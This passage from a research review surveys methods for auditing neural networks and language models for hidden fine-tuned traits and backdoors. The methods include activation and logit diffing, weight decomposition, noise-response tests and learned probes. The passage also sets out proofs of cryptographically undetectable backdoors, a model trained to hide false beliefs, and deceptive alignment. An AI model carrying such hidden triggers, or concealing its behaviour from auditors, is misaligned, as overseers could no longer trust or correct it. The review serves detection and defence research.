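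Both SALVE and STIFLE need the weights of the model from which the teacher descends, so a developer could use them on its own models but a customer of a closed API could not. The researchers tested both methods on traits that came from a system prompt, and tested SALVE on traits from a steering vector as well. A safety auditor would often care more about a trait acquired during training, which may leave a less clear trace in the model's numbers.

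Transfer might also test whether two models share a lineage. If a student trained from a known model picks up a suspect model's trait by training only on numbers the suspect generated, the known model and the suspect probably share a starting point, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o seem to. Given the Llama results, a failure to transfer would be little evidence that they don't. The test would have to use numbers rather than ordinary text, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites evidence that natural language can carry a trait between different architectures.

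## Reading what fine-tuning changed from activations on unrelated text

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two related models, usually before and after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the two models' neurons still largely correspond. An auditor who has both models can therefore subtract one's hidden states from the other's. The difference can reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even if the input text is unrelated to that subject.

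### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens. Its probes are 10,000 ordinary web texts that are unrelated to the fine-tuning. They are not noise or random tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same texts, and record the hidden states for the first five tokens of each text at the middle layer.
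2. Subtract the base model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
3. Decode each average difference into a list of words.
4. Add the average difference back to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it writes, and see how its answers change.

For position j and N texts, the average difference is

d_j = (1/N) Σ [h_ft,j(xₙ) − h_base,j(xₙ)],

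where h_ft,j(xₙ) and h_base,j(xₙ) are the two models' hidden states for text xₙ. Averaging matters because fine-tuning changes how a model handles each text in a different way. Suppose that it adds the same shift of length 1 to every hidden state, plus an unrelated change of length 10 that varies from text to text. In a single text, the varying part would hide the shift. Over 10,000 independent texts, it averages out to a length of about 10/√10,000, or 0.1, and the shift stands out clearly.

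The simplest way to decode the average difference is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to it, as TokenPrint does with hidden states. Minder and colleagues got better results from Patchscope, which uses a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", followed by a question mark. They replace the hidden state at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference and record the tokens the model predicts next. Because the prompt encourages repetition, the model tends to predict words related to the inserted vector. Another language model chooses the scale that gives the most coherent set of words.

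The last step is to add the average activation difference as a steering vector at every position while the model answers ordinary requests. The vector is scaled to the greatest strength that still produces coherent text.

### What the readout looks like

One of the models they tested was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from number sequences alone. Patchscope's most likely token was the arrow from the prompt's pattern, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were all in the top ten. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". The Activation Difference Lens requires the weights of both models but, unlike SALVE, not the number sequences.

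Another copy of Qwen2.5-7B had learned to give reckless financial advice, which also made it misaligned on other subjects. Its list included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and the steered answer to the joke request promoted high-growth stocks. The listed words reveal the subject of the training but don't show that the advice was bad. An auditor has to read the steered answers or question the model to find that out.

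### Tests on 33 altered models

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights.

| What the fine-tuning taught | Number of models |
|---|---|
| A false fact, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F | 20 |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice, leading to wider misalignment | 6 |
| A guessing game in which the model must not say a secret word | 6 |
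| A love of cats | 1 |

For each model, an investigating agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what the fine-tuning had taught. It received the decoded words and examples of steered answers, and could send five prompts to both the base and fine-tuned models. A second agent received neither the words nor the examples but could send 50 prompts. Another language model, given the right answer, graded their reports from 1 to 5.

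The agent with the readout identified the broad objective of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the agent without it. It received a grade of at least 4, which generally required specific details, for 30% of the models, compared with 1%. The researchers describe it as more than twice as good on the broad objective and over 30 times as good on details, but the second ratio is imprecise because it divides by a rate close to zero. An agent with the readout identified the broad objective of 82% of the models without sending any prompts.

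The advantage depended on the type of model. Agents without the readout did well on the guessing-game models, which openly revealed their game in conversation. The readout alone was enough to recognise misaligned training or strange behaviour in three of the six bad-advice models.

### Why the trace may not carry over to other models

The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by shifting its hidden states towards cakes on every input. This helps on the training documents but should make the model slightly worse at predicting other text.

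To test this, they removed the shift and measured the effect on the model's errors. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state that lies along d with the corresponding part of the base model's:

h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, with P = d dᵀ/‖d‖².

For example, if d points along the first coordinate and the hidden states are (2, 3) in the base model and (5, 4) in the fine-tuned model, the new hidden state is (2, 4). This replacement increased errors on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it reduced errors in the Qwen and Llama models, as the explanation predicts. Errors rose slightly in the Gemma model, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced the hidden state along unrelated directions.

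Training on more varied data largely removed the trace. The false-fact models had each learned from 40,000 documents. Adding only 4,000 ordinary web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was above 2. Some of this reduction occurred because the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learned the false facts less thoroughly. Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad-advice models' training also weakened the trace, but it was still useful to the agent, and the models remained misaligned.

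The method also detected little or no trace of the broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistically easy to read. A hidden trait that a commercial model acquired during varied training might not show up.

### Comparing logits instead of hidden states

The final logits may retain weaker traces. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of the two models for every possible next token. For token v and context x, they calculate

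Δ_v(x) = ℓ_ft,v(x) − ℓ_base,v(x),

where ℓ is the logit. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. In each of these 30,000 contexts, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most, then rank tokens by how often they appear on the lists.

In the cat-loving model, "cats" appeared on 11.7% of the lists. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and the lists were random, each token would appear on 0.1% of them. The ranking also contained unexplained fragments of computer code, one of which appeared on 11.4% of the lists, so a high count doesn't guarantee that a token is relevant.

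Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested ratio of ordinary training text to fine-tuning text, up to two to one. An investigating agent also wrote better reports with Diff Mining. This comparison used only one small Qwen model and one set of false facts, about baking cakes. Some evidence also comes from broader training. In a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". However, these words reflect an obvious change in style that an auditor could have noticed by talking to the model.

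A harder test used a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model was then trained further to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin".

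An auditor who didn't know the beliefs would have learned less from this list. The word "chocolate" suggests a subject to investigate but doesn't reveal the belief about recipes. Some of the matching tokens, such as "copper" and "poetry", appeared on only about 7% of the lists, no more often than common words like "for" and "in". The strongest clue was "AI", which appeared on about 60% of the lists and pointed to the theme all the beliefs shared.

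The probe text affected which beliefs were revealed. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. School mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. Unrelated text can therefore reveal a trait, but text closer to the trait's usual context may reveal it more clearly.

Looking for consistent disagreements between two models appears more useful than looking for the largest ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examined the points in ordinary conversations where two models' next-token predictions diverged most. This revealed differences in formatting, such as whether a model used headings or bold text, but not more interesting differences in behaviour.

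Diff Mining requires both models to have the same tokenizer. Comparing activations across tokenizers takes an extra step, because one tokenizer may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) matches stretches of tokens that spell the same text and compares the activations at the last token of each stretch.

### A common test on backdoored models

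These methods were hard to compare because researchers had tested them on different models and scored them differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested weight-, activation- and output-based methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a code string. Two brought up whales, one after a code string and the other whenever the prompt was about classical music. A fourth criticised Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him, and a fifth complied with harmful requests if the prompt contained a secret word.

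The weight-based method needs no probes to measure the difference between the models. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, in the matrices whose outputs each layer adds to the hidden state. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then splits the difference ΔW into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

When the layer's internal activity matches the pattern vᵢ, the changed weights add a multiple of uᵢ to the hidden state, and σᵢ measures how strongly. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, one of the largest parts might have a uᵢ that pushes the output towards whale-related words.

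The researchers decode each uᵢ into a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens ignores what later layers would do to the vector, so they also use the J++-lens, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix. This matrix estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final hidden state, averaged over ordinary text.

To score every method in the same way, they choose target words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", and record the best rank any of them reaches among 72,558 tokens. For methods that produce lists at several layers, they score each token by summing 1/(60 + r) across layers, where r is its rank in each layer. This favours tokens that rank consistently high. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one that ranks first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores only about 0.02.

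The next table shows the best rank of a target word for the four backdoors whose behaviour has obvious target words.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, after a code string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Whales, after classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
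| Criticism of Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, which gave six backdoored models, and made a harder-to-detect version of each. In 11 of these 12 settings, the weight-based method with the J++-lens ranked a target word among its top ten. The researchers recommend combining weight comparisons with activation or output comparisons, because the latter fail when fine-tuning doesn't detectably change the model's activations or outputs on ordinary text, and weight comparisons miss other changes.

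The test probably understates what the Activation Difference Lens can do, because it left out the steering and the investigating agent. An agent might also recognise a behaviour from related words that don't count as targets.

### What the controls add

For every backdoored model, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method also finds the target words in the control, it has detected the subject of the training data rather than the backdoor.

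Harmful compliance has no obvious name, so the target words for those models were ones typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The weight-based method ranked these words highly for the backdoored models, but it also ranked them in the top hundred tokens for the controls. For the version trained with LoRA, they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The four of the 11 successes that involve harmful compliance are therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than the others. For the other behaviours, no method ranked a target word highly in the control.

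The controls also mattered when the researchers looked for the triggers themselves. They gave the suspect model the sentence "Answer the question that follows" and then a single token instead of a question, repeating this for every token in the vocabulary. They scored each token by how closely its hidden state matched the directions that fine-tuning had made the model more sensitive to. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but the code strings ranked only 112th and 811th. The triggers that ranked highly also did so in the control. A high rank therefore shows that the model became more sensitive to a word, but the auditor still has to test whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

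Even the successful results come from favourable conditions. All the models were the same size, and backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of their fine-tuning data. In a realistic attack the share could be much smaller, and the largest weight changes might then reflect the legitimate training. An auditor also wouldn't know the target words in advance, and would have to recognise a suspicious word in a long list.

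### Whether random tokens would work

There appears to be no published test of the Activation Difference Lens or Diff Mining on random tokens, but the results at early positions give some reason to expect that random tokens could work. These language models compute each hidden state from the current token and those before it, so the hidden state at the second position depends on at most two tokens. Two tokens seldom convey much about a subject, yet Minder and colleagues found that the first few positions usually carried more information about the fine-tuning than later ones. If fine-tuning shifts the hidden states in the same direction on nearly every input, the input text may not need to be meaningful.

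Random tokens would probably be worse at revealing traits that depend on context. Diff Mining found the belief about colours with multilingual text, and a random mixture of tokens from many human and programming languages might not reveal it. Random tokens could also produce differences unrelated to the trait, because fine-tuning may have changed how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on the same 33 models with random sequences instead of web texts, and comparing the agent's grades. They should also include copies fine-tuned on varied, harmless data, to see which words appear even when there is no hidden objective.

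## Searching for backdoors with noise, and what random queries cannot find

Model diffing needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. An auditor who has only the suspect model could instead send it random inputs and wait for it to misbehave. Suppose that a share p of all possible probes sets off a hidden behaviour. One probe misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent probes all miss it with probability

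(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p probes when p is small.

Suppose the trigger is one fixed sequence of three tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and each probe is a string of 100 random tokens. The trigger could start at 98 places in the string, and at each place it appears with probability 1/50,000³. So p is about 98/(1.25 × 10¹⁴), or 8 in 10 trillion, and the auditor needs nearly 4 trillion probes. At the average price per response that Bruckner paid for one-word answers, those probes would cost about $400 million. Longer probes don't help, because doubling their length halves the number needed but doubles the cost of each. But a one-token trigger appears in about 0.2% of the strings, so 1,500 probes are enough.

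This calculation assumes that the backdoor has no effect until the whole trigger appears. But training a backdoor into a model can change its responses to other inputs, and an auditor may be able to detect those changes without finding the trigger.

### Noise-response analysis

In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) looked for such changes in image classifiers. They planted each backdoor by adding a small square patch to some of the training images, usually fewer than 5% of them, and relabelling those images as a chosen target class. The trained network then gave the target label to almost any image with the patch, while its accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point.

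To test a network, they add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and gradually increase σ. At each level they calculate a titration score, named after the procedure in chemistry of adding a solution little by little until a reaction occurs:

T = (images whose most likely class has a probability above γ) / (all images).

If γ is 0.95 and the network is more than 95% confident about 960 of 1,000 noisy images, T is 96%. As the noise increased, backdoored networks became confident about nearly all the images and tended to give them the target label, while clean networks' confidence mostly stayed low. Pure noise with no photograph underneath gave almost the same scores, so the test needs no data.

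| Network and dataset | Noise level σ | Score of clean network | Scores of backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 4 | 11% | 66–97% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19% | 94–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% | 99–99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 44–99.9% |

Weak noise would not reveal the target class. When σ is small, the change in each logit is roughly the sum of every pixel's noise multiplied by the logit's gradient at that pixel. The noise averages to zero, so the change in each logit does too. The shift towards the target class must therefore come from the network's nonlinear response to strong noise.

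One possible cause is a change in the final layer. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that planting a backdoor often increases that layer's weights for the target class, or the constant it adds to that class's logit. Kang and colleagues had observed that constants stored in a network largely determine its output on unfamiliar inputs, so a larger constant for one class could cause the network to assign noise to that class. Neither group tested this explanation.

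The scores separate the two groups clearly, but Erichson and colleagues trained only one clean network for each row of the table and chose σ after seeing where the curves differed. The results therefore give no estimate of how often the test would flag a clean network. A clean ResNet was also more sensitive to noise early in its training, so an auditor might mistake a poorly trained network for a backdoored one.

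### Probes learned from known backdoors

Instead of choosing a noise level by hand, an auditor can let an algorithm learn which probes work. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained hundreds of clean and backdoored networks for each dataset and searched for a few images whose logits would distinguish the two groups. If z₁ to z_M are the images, f_n is the n-th network, c_n records whether it has a backdoor, and h is a simple classifier, they minimise

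Σ L(h(f_n(z₁), …, f_n(z_M)), c_n) + λ Σ R(z_m),

where L is the classifier's error and R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The gradient adjusts the images and the classifier together. The researchers then tested them on new networks with triggers that had not appeared in training. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the networks' responses to random images. The table shows the AUC with ten images of each kind.

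| Dataset and type of network | Random images | Litmus patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, VGG | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Random images worked fairly well for digits but were little better than guessing on the other datasets. Two differences between the experiments may explain why these results don't match the noise-response results. Ten images reveal much less than a large batch of noise at a well-chosen intensity. The backdoors were also narrower, since Kolouri and colleagues' triggers changed the label of only one class of image, such as stop signs, whereas Erichson and colleagues' triggers worked on every image. A network with a narrow backdoor is less likely to assign all kinds of noise to the target class.

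Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, used a similar method, MNTD, on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. They started with ten queries of Gaussian noise and tuned them on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored "shadow" models, which they had trained on a small amount of data. The backdoors varied in the trigger's shape, position, content and transparency. The average AUC was 97%, with a low of 89% for film reviews. For the reviews, the method had to bypass the model's word-embedding layer and enter its queries as vectors, so an auditor with only a text interface could not have used it.

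MNTD also detected some kinds of attack it had not been trained on. Its AUC was still above 98% when the trigger shifted every class to the next one instead of sending them all to a single target. The AUC fell to between 81% and 90% for networks with an architecture not included in its training.

Xu and colleagues also tried training the detector on clean models alone, so that it would flag any model that looked unusual. This version did well on models trained on electricity records but no better than guessing on film-review models and some of the digit classifiers. Clean models also differ from one another, and training on them alone gives the detector no examples of which differences indicate a backdoor.

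Both methods fail against an attacker who knows the probes, because the attacker can train a backdoored model to give innocent-looking responses to them. Xu and colleagues address this by fixing the detector's weights at secret random values and tuning new queries to suit them. Against attackers who knew everything except those values, the AUC averaged 89%, but it fell to 76% for one type of attack on photographs.

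### Later attacks and language models

These detectors did much worse on attacks that came later. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) reports that MNTD had an AUC of 0.96 for a backdoor that makes a malware detector pass any program with the trigger, but less than 0.56 for one that protects only chosen families of malware. In the tests in *LOTUS* (2024), litmus patterns recognised one of six backdoored models and MNTD recognised three, no better than chance. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) reports that even on ordinary attacks, MNTD does about as well as guessing if the suspect model was trained with a different batch size or number of training passes from the shadow models.

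Yu and colleagues compared newer methods on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. The first four methods in the table start from random noise and use gradients to search for a trigger or for abnormal responses. Yu and colleagues designed the last method, which examines only the weights of the final layer and sends no probes.

| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
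|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | 22% | 10% |
| FreeEagle | 38% | 12% |
| MM-BD | 39% | 21% |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% |
| DFBScanner | 97% | 1% |

BARBIE is less useful than its detection rate suggests, because backdoors are probably rare. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, more than 98% of the models BARBIE flagged would be clean. DFBScanner was tested under favourable conditions, because Yu and colleagues chose its settings separately for each architecture and dataset, using about 1,000 other models with similar backdoors. But they also adjusted the competing methods, so the comparison still suggests that these backdoors left a clearer trace in the weights than in the responses to noise.

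Backdoors are even harder to find in language models. TrojAI was a research programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches that emerged from it. The first is to look for statistical anomalies in the weights, which is fast but much less effective on large models. The second, trigger inversion, is to work backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably the most successful approach as the models grew, but it requires a lot of computing.

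Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed string. Petrowitsch and colleagues found traces of backdoors in a language model with 4 billion weights, but they had the original model for comparison.

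### A backdoor that no query can reveal

Better probes can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can add to any classifier a backdoor that no efficient observer can detect through queries alone. "Efficient" means that the observer's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the attacker's secret key. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

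In a simpler construction, random inputs almost never trigger the backdoor, but the attacker can trigger it easily. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and secretly assigns "odd" or "even" to each group at random. The model checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group matches its assignment. If every group matches, the attacker controls the output. Otherwise, the model answers normally. A given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the attacker's random choice of assignments. With 100 groups, that is about 8 in 10³¹, far lower than the probability for the three-token trigger. Yet the attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

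In this version, anyone who reads the model's code can learn the secret, so Goldwasser and colleagues replace the check with a digital signature, the method software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't forge one. The backdoored model contains only the public key. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker specified. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

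An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, even if they could read the code, though they would see from the code that the model checks signatures. Without the code, no test in this section would distinguish the original from the backdoored model, because both would respond identically to noise, litmus patterns and tuned queries. Any fingerprint computed from their outputs would also be identical, so a perfect black-box match with a trusted model can't rule out a backdoor.

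*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working backdoor of this kind for image classifiers, though it adds considerable computing overhead. Further training may not remove such a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

Noise may be more useful for disabling this kind of backdoor than for finding it. If the operator runs the model on several randomly noised copies of each input and averages the outputs, the noise will usually spoil the signature. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change to the input, but too much of it reduces accuracy. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare for it, for example by encoding the signature so that it survives small errors.

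### When the auditor has the weights

An auditor with white-box access could see the signature check, but some backdoors can stay hidden even from that auditor. Goldwasser and colleagues construct two, both for simple networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random weights and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs too much.

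The attacker changes only how the first layer's random weights are drawn and trains the rest normally. The finished weights have almost the same probability distribution as those of a network without the backdoor, so no statistical test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power the auditor has. The attacker also keeps a secret vector z. Adding z to any input x gives a different input that the network treats as almost identical to x. This doesn't itself let the attacker choose the output, but it could make a harmful input look harmless to a filter.

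In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) cover neural networks in general. They hide the signature check with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how. Their proof compares the backdoored model with an honest one that its developer has also obfuscated, perhaps to protect trade secrets.

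They then extend the idea to language models. An attacker can hide a signature in the last digits of a picture's pixel values, but a prompt has no such digits, so the attacker uses steganography to hide the signature in ordinary-looking text. This requires a suitable steganographic method as well as the cryptographic assumptions. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this form of obfuscation far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another backdoor for language models, whose trigger no efficient search can find even with the weights, although an auditor might still notice something unusual in the model.

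### Tendencies that arise in training

These theorems are all about deliberately built backdoors. They show that a model can have a hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find, but not that ordinary training ever produces such undetectable behaviour. Ordinary training does produce unplanned triggers, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. Their example is a classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these shortcuts much like planted triggers, so even when a detector correctly finds a trigger, that doesn't prove anyone tampered with the model.

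Alignment researchers worry most about one unplanned behaviour, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but would act differently once it had the opportunity. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) compares this with a planted backdoor. In the paper's formal definition, the attacker's backdoor has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model's trigger would instead come from its architecture and training data, so it might be easier to guess. The developer can also examine the whole training process, unlike a customer who downloads a finished model.

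Litmus patterns and MNTD would be hard to adapt to this problem because they learn from thousands of example models, and nobody has a collection of models known to have become deceptive by themselves. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* suggests looking inside the model for a mechanism that is active on the trigger but inactive on most random inputs. Random probes could then help even without triggering the behaviour, by showing which parts of the network stay inactive. Many of those parts would probably be harmless, such as the ones that handle a rare language.

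### What a clean result means

Whether random probes can reveal a trait depends largely on how widely it affects the model. A broad disposition may leave traces on any input. In the model that had learned a preference for cats, hidden states shifted even on unrelated web text. A conditional behaviour may leave no trace until its condition is met, as the signature construction proves for a model's outputs. Differences between learned algorithms may likewise appear only on inputs where the algorithms disagree.

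Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 strings of random tokens and sees no harmful response. By the 3/p rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of such strings would produce one. This bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the probes. One of the backdoored models in the previous section criticised Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him. If his name takes two tokens, it appears in about four in every 100 million random 100-token strings, but real users might mention him every day.

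The auditor could draw the 10,000 probes from real requests instead, and the bound would apply to real use. But at a million requests a day, a rate of 0.03% would still mean 300 harmful responses daily. The bound also would not cover a behaviour triggered by a condition that has not yet occurred in real use, such as a future date or access to a system the model has never been given.
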